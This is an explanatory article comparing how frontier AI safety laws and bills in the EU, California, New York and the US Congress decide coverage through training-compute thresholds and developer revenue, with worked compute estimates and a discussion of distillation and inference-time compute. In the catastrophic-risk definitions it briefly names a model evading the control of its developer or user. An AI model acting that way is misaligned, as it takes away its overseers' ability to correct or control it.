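# How safety rules for advanced AI decide which systems they cover and which tests count

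## What a safety rule for advanced AI contains

Safety rules for advanced AI are laws, and some weaker official instruments, that put duties on the companies building the most capable AI models. They are meant to prevent large-scale harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped design, or a cyberattack that a model ran by itself. Most are recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois followed with narrower statutes in 2025 and 2026. The US Congress has several bills before it but has passed none.

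Safety rules for advanced AI have come to impose similar duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes, found the same four obligations in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and reduce them. The texts differed on which companies, models and harms they covered. The four obligations also leave open which tests count as a risk assessment, and until someone settles that, the duty to assess risk means little.

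### Five parts of a rule

A complete rule of this kind has five parts. The coverage clause fixes which models or developers the rule binds. The duty is what they have to do, and the test method is the procedure for finding out whether a model is dangerous. Then there is a tester or checker, who runs the test or reviews it, and a consequence, which follows from a bad result or from breaking the rule. Here is an invented provision with all five:

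> A developer that has trained a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations must, before releasing the model, determine whether it can give a person without scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer must use the method the National Institute has published for this purpose. A laboratory licensed by the Institute must repeat the test and report the result. If the model gives such help, the developer must not release it until the laboratory confirms that new safeguards prevent this. A developer that breaks this rule must pay up to $1 million for each day of the breach.

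The coverage clause is the opening phrase, up to "operations". The duty is to make a determination before release. The method is in the second sentence, and the checker is in the third. The consequences are a block on release and a fine.

Removing parts of the rule shows what each one does. Without the sentence on method, one developer could ask its model twenty multiple-choice questions while another watched fifty volunteers work in a laboratory for a month, and both would comply. Without the outside laboratory, only the developer, which wants to release the model, would read the result. And if the figure in the opening phrase were ten times higher, the rule might apply to nobody, however well drafted the rest was.

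The terms "model evaluation" and "technical standard" both concern a rule's test method. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Examples include a set of hacking exercises or a week in which specialists try to get past the model's safeguards. A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out a method or specification so that different people can apply it and get comparable results. Standards are voluntary by default but gain legal weight when a statute refers to them.

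Real texts fill the five slots unevenly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on catastrophic risk from AI, has something in each. Coverage depends on a developer's training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and, for the heavier duties, on its revenue and spending. The larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the very largest must also hire a licensed private assessor. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation per day for breaching these duties and up to $10 million for breaching an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could use such an order to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill is least detailed on method and contains no test. Would-be assessors propose their own benchmarks and metrics, and a Commerce Department official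 decides whether they are adequate.

California's statute requires even less on this point. According to the official digest of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice. The developer must therefore explain its use of methods but does not have to use any particular one.

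Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, has a different mix of these parts. Under the text printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency settles coverage by deciding which models count, and the method is a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities. The order places no duty on developers, who may voluntarily give the government early access to a model.

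### Models, systems and developers

A model is a trained program. In practice it is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how an input becomes an output. Training adjusts these weights. A system is a product built on a model by adding instructions, a user interface, filters, and perhaps tools such as a web browser. The developer is whoever trained the model. The EU Act uses the word "provider" for the company that places the model on the market. OpenAI both trains its models and runs ChatGPT, a system built on them. A recruitment firm that rents one of those models and turns it into a CV sorter has built a system without training a model.

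Legislators can attach duties at any of these points. New York's and California's laws bind only model developers, as CSIS notes, while SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered auditors and the companies that rent out computing power. The distinction could also divide federal from state power over AI. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act in its July form would stop states from adding their own catastrophic-risk duties for developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would leave them free to regulate the businesses and people who use AI.

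The older approach to product safety starts from intended use, and most of the EU AI Act still works that way. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, based on what people use AI systems for. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and classes other uses as high-risk, including exam scoring and CV sorting. Most systems fall into the lowest level, which carries few duties or none. This approach works reasonably well for a CV sorter because its maker knows what it is for.

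Classifying systems by their use works badly for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose when training ends. The same weights can sort CVs, mark exams and suggest recipes, so they fall into several of the Commission's levels at once. Customers also won't declare the uses that most worry legislators. And the same ability is often both dangerous and useful. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself. Both intruders and people defending networks would want that ability. Executive Order 14409 accounts for both uses by directing officials to set a threshold for models with advanced cyber capabilities and, where appropriate, to help rural hospitals and community banks get access to such models for their own defence.

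The newer definitions are based on generality. The FRONTIER Act defines a foundation model as one that a developer has trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and made adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The EU Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The two definitions cover nearly the same models, though the American one focuses more on how the developer built the model and the European one on what the model can do. Both would probably leave out a specialised model that only designs proteins, even if it could help someone build a weapon.

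Generality alone would cover too many models, so each regime adds a threshold for its stricter duties. In the American texts, a foundation model becomes a "frontier model" when its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. The EU Act presumes that a model belongs in its stricter class when its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

### What "risk-based" means

The harms differ too. Under the FRONTIER Act, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to take one of these forms:

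- the model gives help, not publicly available, in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill's wording narrows this considerably. A thousand separate frauds that together cost $1 billion would not qualify, because they are not one incident. A stock-market crash would not qualify either, because the bill's definition of "property" excludes loss of equity value. The state laws set similar minimums of 50 to 100 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

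The EU Act's "systemic risk" is broader than California's "catastrophic risk." It means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and it includes harms such as mass manipulation, violations of rights and disruption of infrastructure. A model-driven campaign to mislead voters could therefore count as a systemic risk under the EU Act but not as a catastrophic risk under California's law.

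Officials and sponsors describe most of these rules as "risk-based", meaning that duties rise with the probability and size of the harm. The simplest version multiplies the two to get expected harm. A 1-in-10 chance of killing 10 people and a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people each equal one expected death. Only the second could count as catastrophic under a 50-person floor, so these laws already give extra weight to size. The FRONTIER Act comes close to writing the calculation into law. It measures adequate safety by whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of each.

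Nobody can observe *p*, and there is no series of AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. Suppose that 300 comparable models each ran for a year without a catastrophe. By a standard rule of thumb, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3/*n* when *n* trials produce no events, so this record would rule out only probabilities above roughly 1% per model per year. That is little reassurance for an event that could kill thousands. The next model will also be more capable than those 300, so the record may not apply to it.

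Laws therefore use proxies that officials can observe and that should correlate with risk: training compute, the developer's revenue and spending, scores on capability tests, or an official's judgement about a particular model. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives requires the responsible official to set thresholds that cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and exclude the rest. Proxies can still miss some risky models, and a finding in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that this may require more legislation.

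Readers therefore learn little from the label "risk-based" about who a rule binds. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described the FRONTIER Act as risk-based, with requirements that vary with the size of the developer. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, wrote that the same bill would set obligations according to what a system can do. The July text supports the first description. Its tiers depend on operations and dollars, and a model's abilities matter later, when a developer that is already covered assesses them.

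### The main instruments in December 2026

| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopted June 2024 | Binding EU regulation | Commission has had enforcement powers over model providers since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Binding state law | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Binding state law | Takes effect January 2027 |
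| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Binding state law | Enacted; yearly independent audits begin in 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | Directs federal agencies; voluntary for developers | In force |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | None; a bill | In House committee, under revision |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Follows the company's 2025 proposal | None; a private text | A suggestion to legislators |

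The three state laws are the only binding American statutes in the table, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that count. California's came first, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, also lists Connecticut among the states that have acted, though its law covers only internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. The Trump administration has tried to push state AI laws aside, partly through a Justice Department task force set up to challenge them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of those attempts is a statute, and Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that there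 was still no comprehensive federal law at the start of December.

The status of the FRONTIER Act is the least settled. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

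After the elections of 3 November gave Democrats both chambers of the next Congress, Trahan published an outline of a changed bill on 19 November. The new version would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Its full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico, as cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January lapses and must be reintroduced. The July text is still worth close study because it is the most detailed federal proposal with support from both parties, but its figures could change.

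The executive order is voluntary in that it creates no duty for developers and expressly authorises no licensing requirement, but the government has other powers. CSIS reports that on 12 June, ten days after the order was signed, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A model can therefore be restricted under a law written for another purpose, even if its developer falls outside every coverage clause in the table.

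Anthropic's texts are not binding on anyone, including the company itself. Its 2025 proposal, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, matters mainly because the company wrote it to influence the state bills then under debate and offered it as a model for federal, state or international law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the closest parallel in Asia to the American and European rules, because some of its safety duties apply above a training-compute threshold set by presidential decree. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, instead apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They therefore cover a small model behind a public chatbot but not a much larger one that a company keeps for its own research.

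## Coverage by training compute

Most of the binding rules for advanced AI start from training compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and training a large model takes so many that laws write the totals as powers of ten. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU Act's threshold of 10^25.

### Estimating training compute

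A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model predicts the next token from the ones before it (the forward pass). The training program then works back through the network to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass). Parameters are the weights and any other adjustable numbers in the model. The forward pass takes about two operations for each parameter and each token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. A dense model uses every parameter on every token, so the total is roughly

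*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is training compute, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula to developers of large dense models.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

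Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists the same figure, which is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. On compute alone, the model belongs in the EU's stricter class but is not a "frontier model" in California or New York.

The formula needs one change for a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Only the parameters that run on a token cost anything, so *P* should be the number of active parameters. For a hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the estimate is

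6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

which is below both thresholds. This model might have 500 billion parameters in total, more than Llama, and it read almost twice as much text. Someone who put the total into the formula by mistake would get 9 × 10^25 and wrongly place it in the EU's stricter class.

Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed they achieved. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Developers may choose either method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. All operations count equally, including those done in lower-precision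 arithmetic.

That 30% matters near a threshold. The hypothetical model's true total could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, and the top of that range exceeds the EU threshold.

### Where the thresholds came from

| Threshold | Origin | What passing it does | Llama 3.1-405B | Hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Indicates a general-purpose AI model, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Above | Above |
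| 10^25 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Creates a presumption that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk class | Above | Below |
| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | In the later state laws and the FRONTIER Act, makes a foundation model a "frontier model" | Below | Below |

The American compute threshold is the oldest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) traces it to President Biden's Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold. No known model had used that much training compute when the order was issued in 2023. The first in Epoch's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025 and which used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations.

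The EU threshold of 10^25 also dates from 2023, but it was already below the training compute of that year's best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch estimates at 2.1 × 10^25. The EU rule would therefore cover the leading model on the market, whereas the American rule was written for models that did not exist yet. The EU threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026 on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page.

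The figure of 10^23 has the least legal weight. The Act defines a general-purpose model in words, and one of its recitals (explanatory passages before the articles) mentions models with at least a billion parameters. To turn this into a compute figure, the European Commission estimated the training compute of eight small models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The Commission's draft had proposed 10^22, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its original example models, which academics and non-profits had built purely for research, were unrepresentative.

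Training compute is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 floating-point operations, and a model trained with fewer than 10^23 can still be general-purpose if it does many things well.

### What counts towards the total

The formula covers a single training run, but developers now do much more. After pre-training, the long first run on general text, they usually fine-tune the model on selected examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models also generate synthetic text for training. A law that counted only pre-training compute would leave out the compute used for these other steps.

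California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Its definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

The EU rules are more detailed. The Act's recitals name pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes the training of any existing weights they merge into the model or use as its starting point. They can leave out:

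- safety tests and other evaluations;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, where people learned something but the model did not;
- the training of reward models, the separate models that score attempts in reinforcement learning;
- synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs taught the new one.

The annex that sets out these rules does not mention reinforcement learning by name. The compute used for its parameter updates clearly counts, because the annex includes any compute that directly contributes to such updates. The compute used to generate the model's attempts during training probably counts too, because the attempts are a form of non-public synthetic data. It would help if the annex stated this explicitly, since generating the attempts can take much of the compute.

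For synthetic data that is not public, developers must count the compute used to generate the samples they discarded as well as those they kept, which can decide whether the Act's stricter duties apply. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model has it generate 12 trillion tokens of solutions to mathematics and coding problems, then trains it on the best 1.2 trillion. Generating the tokens requires only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter and token, so it adds 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Training on the kept tokens adds 3.6 × 10^23. This brings the total to about 1.06 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. If only the kept tokens counted, the total would be 9.5 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

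### The case for compute

The best argument for compute is that a developer knows the figure early. Large training runs need months of planning and a reserved block of chips, so the European Commission expects developers to estimate the total before pre-training starts. If the estimate is over 10^25, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is under, they have to keep monitoring it, which is how the developer in the example above would learn that it had passed the threshold. Abilities can't be tested until there is a model, and by then someone could steal its weights.

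Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also favour early notice in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. In their study for the Commission's research service, they propose that developers should have to notify when they commit resources to pre-training. They also ask for more clarity on how certain a developer must be that its model will pass the threshold.

Compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold tends to exclude small developers. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed needs about 5.6 million hours to perform 10^25 operations and 56 million hours to perform 10^26. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $11 million and $112 million. With 10,000 chips, the runs would take 23 days and 234 days. Nobody would train a model on this scale by accident, and few university laboratories could do it. The vetoed SB 1047 would have set a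 cost threshold of $100 million, close to the estimate here for 10^26 operations.

The median projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is that computing power per dollar will grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate, the cost of reaching 10^26 FLOP would halve roughly every two and a half years.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four practical advantages of regulating compute: large data centres are hard to hide (detectability), suppliers can refuse to sell chips (excludability), inspectors can count chips (quantifiability), and few companies make them (supply-chain concentration). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using these advantages for enforcement, by making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. Nothing similar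 would work for a threshold based on benchmark scores.

There is decent evidence that training compute is related to ability, as rules based on compute assume. To fill gaps in its data, Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from their benchmark scores. When it tried the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is fairly good given that compute varied more than fiftyfold among those models. But the error for DeepSeek-v2 was more than fourfold, and Epoch calibrated the method only on models of similar efficiency. It also declined to use the method on "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which do much more computation while answering.

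Developers can measure their compute much more easily than anyone else can. Of the 33 models Epoch lists at or above 10^25 FLOP, only nine have compute estimates it rates as high-precision. Epoch suspects another 22 models are below the threshold but can't rule out that some are above it. Outsiders often can't tell whether the law covers a model, so a regulator depends on the developer's own figure unless it can inspect the developer's records.

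### How many models pass each threshold

| Threshold | Models Epoch had found by mid-2025 | Projections |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | At least 324 | None |
| 10^25 | 33, with 22 more uncertain | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 | 2 with an estimate above it | About 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028, over 200 by 2030 |

The two models in the bottom row are Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though Epoch AI calls its figure for Opus 4 speculative. Other models may belong in that row, because Epoch gives no figure for several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The projection for 10^25 comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Epoch's *Data on AI Models* shows that an average of roughly two new models a month were already passing the EU threshold in 2024.

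To project how many models will exceed 10^26, Epoch AI assumed that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6 times a year and that the other models would be distributed below it as in past years. The median projection for 2030 is 235 models. The figure is 61 if investment stalls and only one or two developers stay at the frontier, and 528 if investment booms and there are many competitors. For 2027, the scenarios range from about 10 to 80 models. The newest entries on Epoch's list date from around the middle of 2025, so the list can't show which path the industry has taken since.

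These counts also leave some models out, because Epoch projects only "notable" ones, such as those that set a record or that researchers cite widely. People choose them by hand, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cautions that the data set is not a census. The omissions make little difference near the frontier, where almost every model is notable, but a large difference at lower levels of compute. Only 156 of the 324 models above 10^23 counted as notable.

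Epoch also counts one model per large training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count as one. The European Commission takes a similar view of later versions that a provider makes of its own model. A law that treated every released variant as a new model would cover many more models.

By 2030, on the median projection, 10^26 operations would be an average amount of training compute for a notable model. A rule with that threshold, written to cover the best models from a handful of companies, would then cover hundreds of models, and the regulator would need to hire more staff or raise the threshold.

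### Efficiency gains

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. If the compute that a given ability needs falls by a factor *r* every year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

*t* = 1 / log₁₀(*r*)

The value of *r* is uncertain. Epoch AI reports estimates between 1.8 and 5.3, and writers on compute policy use round figures such as 3 and 6.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until an ability that took 10^26 takes 10^25 | Compute it takes after three years |
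|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | 3.9 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 5.3× | 1.4 | 6.7 × 10^23 |
| 6× | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Executive Order 14110 is now about three years old. By this arithmetic, a developer could today produce whatever ability its drafters expected at 10^26 without crossing the American threshold and, under most of these rates, without crossing the European one either. These rates are averages over many tasks, and progress on a particular dangerous skill, such as designing a pathogen, could be faster or slower. But even the lowest rate is enough to make a fixed threshold ineffective within a few years.

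It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold in response. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* recommends raising it over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. If a threshold of 10^26 kept pace with Epoch's growth rate of 4.6 times a year, it would reach about 2 × 10^27 after two years. A legislator who wanted to keep covering the same level of ability, with efficiency improving threefold a year, would have to lower it to about 10^25 over the same period, making it almost 200 times smaller than the raised threshold.

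Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. A rising threshold makes sense if the main worry is new, unexamined abilities. The EU Act is closer to this approach, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission says that this is not a fixed level. The American laws define catastrophic risk by fixed minimums for casualties and damage. A model that can help cause that much harm does not become safer when better models come out. By that reasoning, the threshold should fall, and covering 200 models is a problem only if most of them are harmless.

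### Distillation

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model gets some of the benefit of the larger model's training without repeating it. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of which were generated by Llama 3.1-405B. Training takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations and generating the Llama tokens takes 8 × 10^23. The total under the EU rules is 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the threshold, although Llama 3.1-405B itself is well above it. If the developer uses a public set of Llama outputs, the total also excludes the compute used to generate them.

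The rules are less clear for a company that distils its own large model. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. This suggests that a small model inherits its parent's status. But the annex says that the parent's compute need not count, even where the two are the same model, so a company could cite either passage.

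Distillation is one of several ways to avoid a compute threshold. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Pistillo and Villalobos identified four techniques for building a model with frontier abilities while staying below the threshold. Developers can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a trained model by adding to it, or use unusually large amounts of compute when the model answers. The EU counting rules already cover much of the reuse and expansion, because they count the compute used to train any weights that go into the new model. Fine-tuning someone else's model raises the separate problem of who becomes responsible for it. Neither the EU total nor the American one includes compute used when the model answers.

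### Computation at answering time

A trained model can do better if it uses more computation on each question. It can reason at length before answering, or produce many attempts and pick the best. People in the field call this computation inference-time compute, where inference means running a model after training.

Inference takes very little compute compared with training. The hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 operations per token. A user who asks for 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, each 10,000 tokens long, uses 10^18 operations, or about a nine-millionth of the training compute. Someone with one harmful goal could easily afford that, and it would not change the model's legal status. *Beyond Training* found that every regime in its survey uses training compute to trigger duties and that none attaches a duty to inference.

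It is less clear how much ability extra inference compute adds. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability which needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 with enough sampling and reasoning. That is far below both thresholds, but the paper presents it only as a possibility. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) agrees that this approach could break compute thresholds but is more cautious about the size of the effect. Older models tend to plateau, so one at GPT-4's level might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute, and getting past the plateau takes substantial research. The paper also cites a case where performance kept improving across a 10,000-fold increase. The threat to compute thresholds is therefore greatest from models that developers have specifically trained to use long reasoning, and much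 smaller from an arbitrary old model given a lot of inference compute.

Legislators can't easily add inference compute to the total. As *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out, the total would then depend on how each customer uses the model, so the same weights could be under the threshold for one customer and over it for another. The paper tentatively suggests a second, lower training threshold alongside 10^26. Coverage would then still depend on the model rather than its use, but the rule would also cover more models that never get a large inference budget.

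The EU rules already count some inference toward training compute. If a developer uses a model to generate non-public data and then trains on that data, the compute used to generate it counts. The rules leave out inference that happens after release.

### A first filter or the wrong measure

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as an initial filter. They argued that passing the threshold should lead to notification and closer scrutiny, and that regulators should update the threshold and use it alongside other measures. They also considered alternatives, including direct estimates of risk, capability tests and "effective compute", which adjusts total training compute for gains in efficiency.

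The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized the use of training-compute thresholds in the same year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as saying that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Both sides can accept nearly all the same facts about efficiency and inference, but they disagree about how much a threshold has to achieve. A filter can cover some harmless models, because the result is a notification and some tests, but it shouldn't miss dangerous ones unless something else catches them. Distillation, inference and better algorithms all cause misses, and they have become more important since 2024, so Hooker's objection is stronger now than when she made it. Her argument is weaker against using compute to find the companies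 at the frontier, because new abilities still tend to show up first in models from developers with a great deal of compute, and those developers know their totals in advance.

Later defenders mostly concede the weakness and ask what would work better. The European Commission's guidelines call compute an imperfect proxy but consider it the most suitable approach at present for identifying general-purpose models. *The California Report* argues more broadly that risk varies continuously while any threshold divides it at one point, so legislators have to compromise between what they care about and what they can measure. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, propose regular reviews of the threshold, with experts involved. If the reviews happen, they answer the efficiency objection fairly well. They do much less to address distillation and inference, which make the ability represented by a given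 amount of training compute vary from model to model, so no single threshold suits them all.

The European record on reviews is not encouraging so far. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that reviewing the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

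The EU Act's compute threshold works partly as the filter that Heim and Koessler propose. Passing 10^25 operations triggers the stricter duties at once, but a provider can argue that its model does not belong in the class, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. The definition in California's SB 53 allows neither adjustment. A foundation model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it turns out to be mediocre, while one trained with 9 × 10^25 is not, even if tests show that it can carry out a cyberattack by itself.

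## Coverage by the developer's revenue and spending

Under the American laws, training a model with more than 10^26 operations subjects a developer only to the lighter duties. The duties to write a safety framework and pay for an outside audit also depend on how much money the developer earns or spends. The EU Act's compute presumption has no such condition, so it applies equally to a startup and a trillion-dollar company.

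### Why laws look at the developer

Legislators mostly want to spare small firms. A finding in California's SB 53, as printed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), calls for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A compute threshold protects small firms less as computing gets cheaper, but a threshold based on a company's own revenue keeps exempting them.

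Many precautions also apply to the whole company rather than to any one model, such as vetting staff, securing servers and deciding who can delay a release. A developer's secrets include training methods as well as models, and a rival that stole a powerful method could build its own dangerous model without taking any weights.

### Revenue in the state laws

SB 53 places its heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The bill originally set this threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *More on SB 53*, a commentary, points out that the revenue does not have to come from AI. A supermarket chain with more than $500 million in grocery sales would therefore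 count as large if it trained one frontier model, while an AI company with $400 million in subscription revenue would not.

Every frontier developer in California, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering such matters as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers have to do more:

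- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency reports;
- send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The penalty clause, which sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. Its safety staff can still sue if it punishes them for reporting a serious danger.

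The New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025) originally defined a large developer differently, as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. The total included only final training runs, at average US cloud prices, so it excluded salaries and failed experiments.

This test added very little because the bill's main definition of a frontier model already required a compute cost above $100 million, so anyone who had trained one such model automatically met it. The test mattered only for a developer whose frontier models were all distilled from larger ones. The bill counted a distilled model as a frontier model if it cost more than $5 million, so a developer might have needed nearly twenty of them to qualify as large.

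Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the compute-cost test with California's $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that this narrowed the group of large developers. A company that had spent $300 million on compute and had no revenue would have counted as a large developer before the amendment but not after it.

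The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) also leaves out the distillation clause and the original ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The remaining duties mostly match California's, but the deadline for incident reports is shorter, at 72 hours. Large developers must also disclose their main owners and share the cost of the office that administers the law.

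### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives tests revenue and spending together, using totals for the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. These totals are recalculated on the first day of every month.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours |
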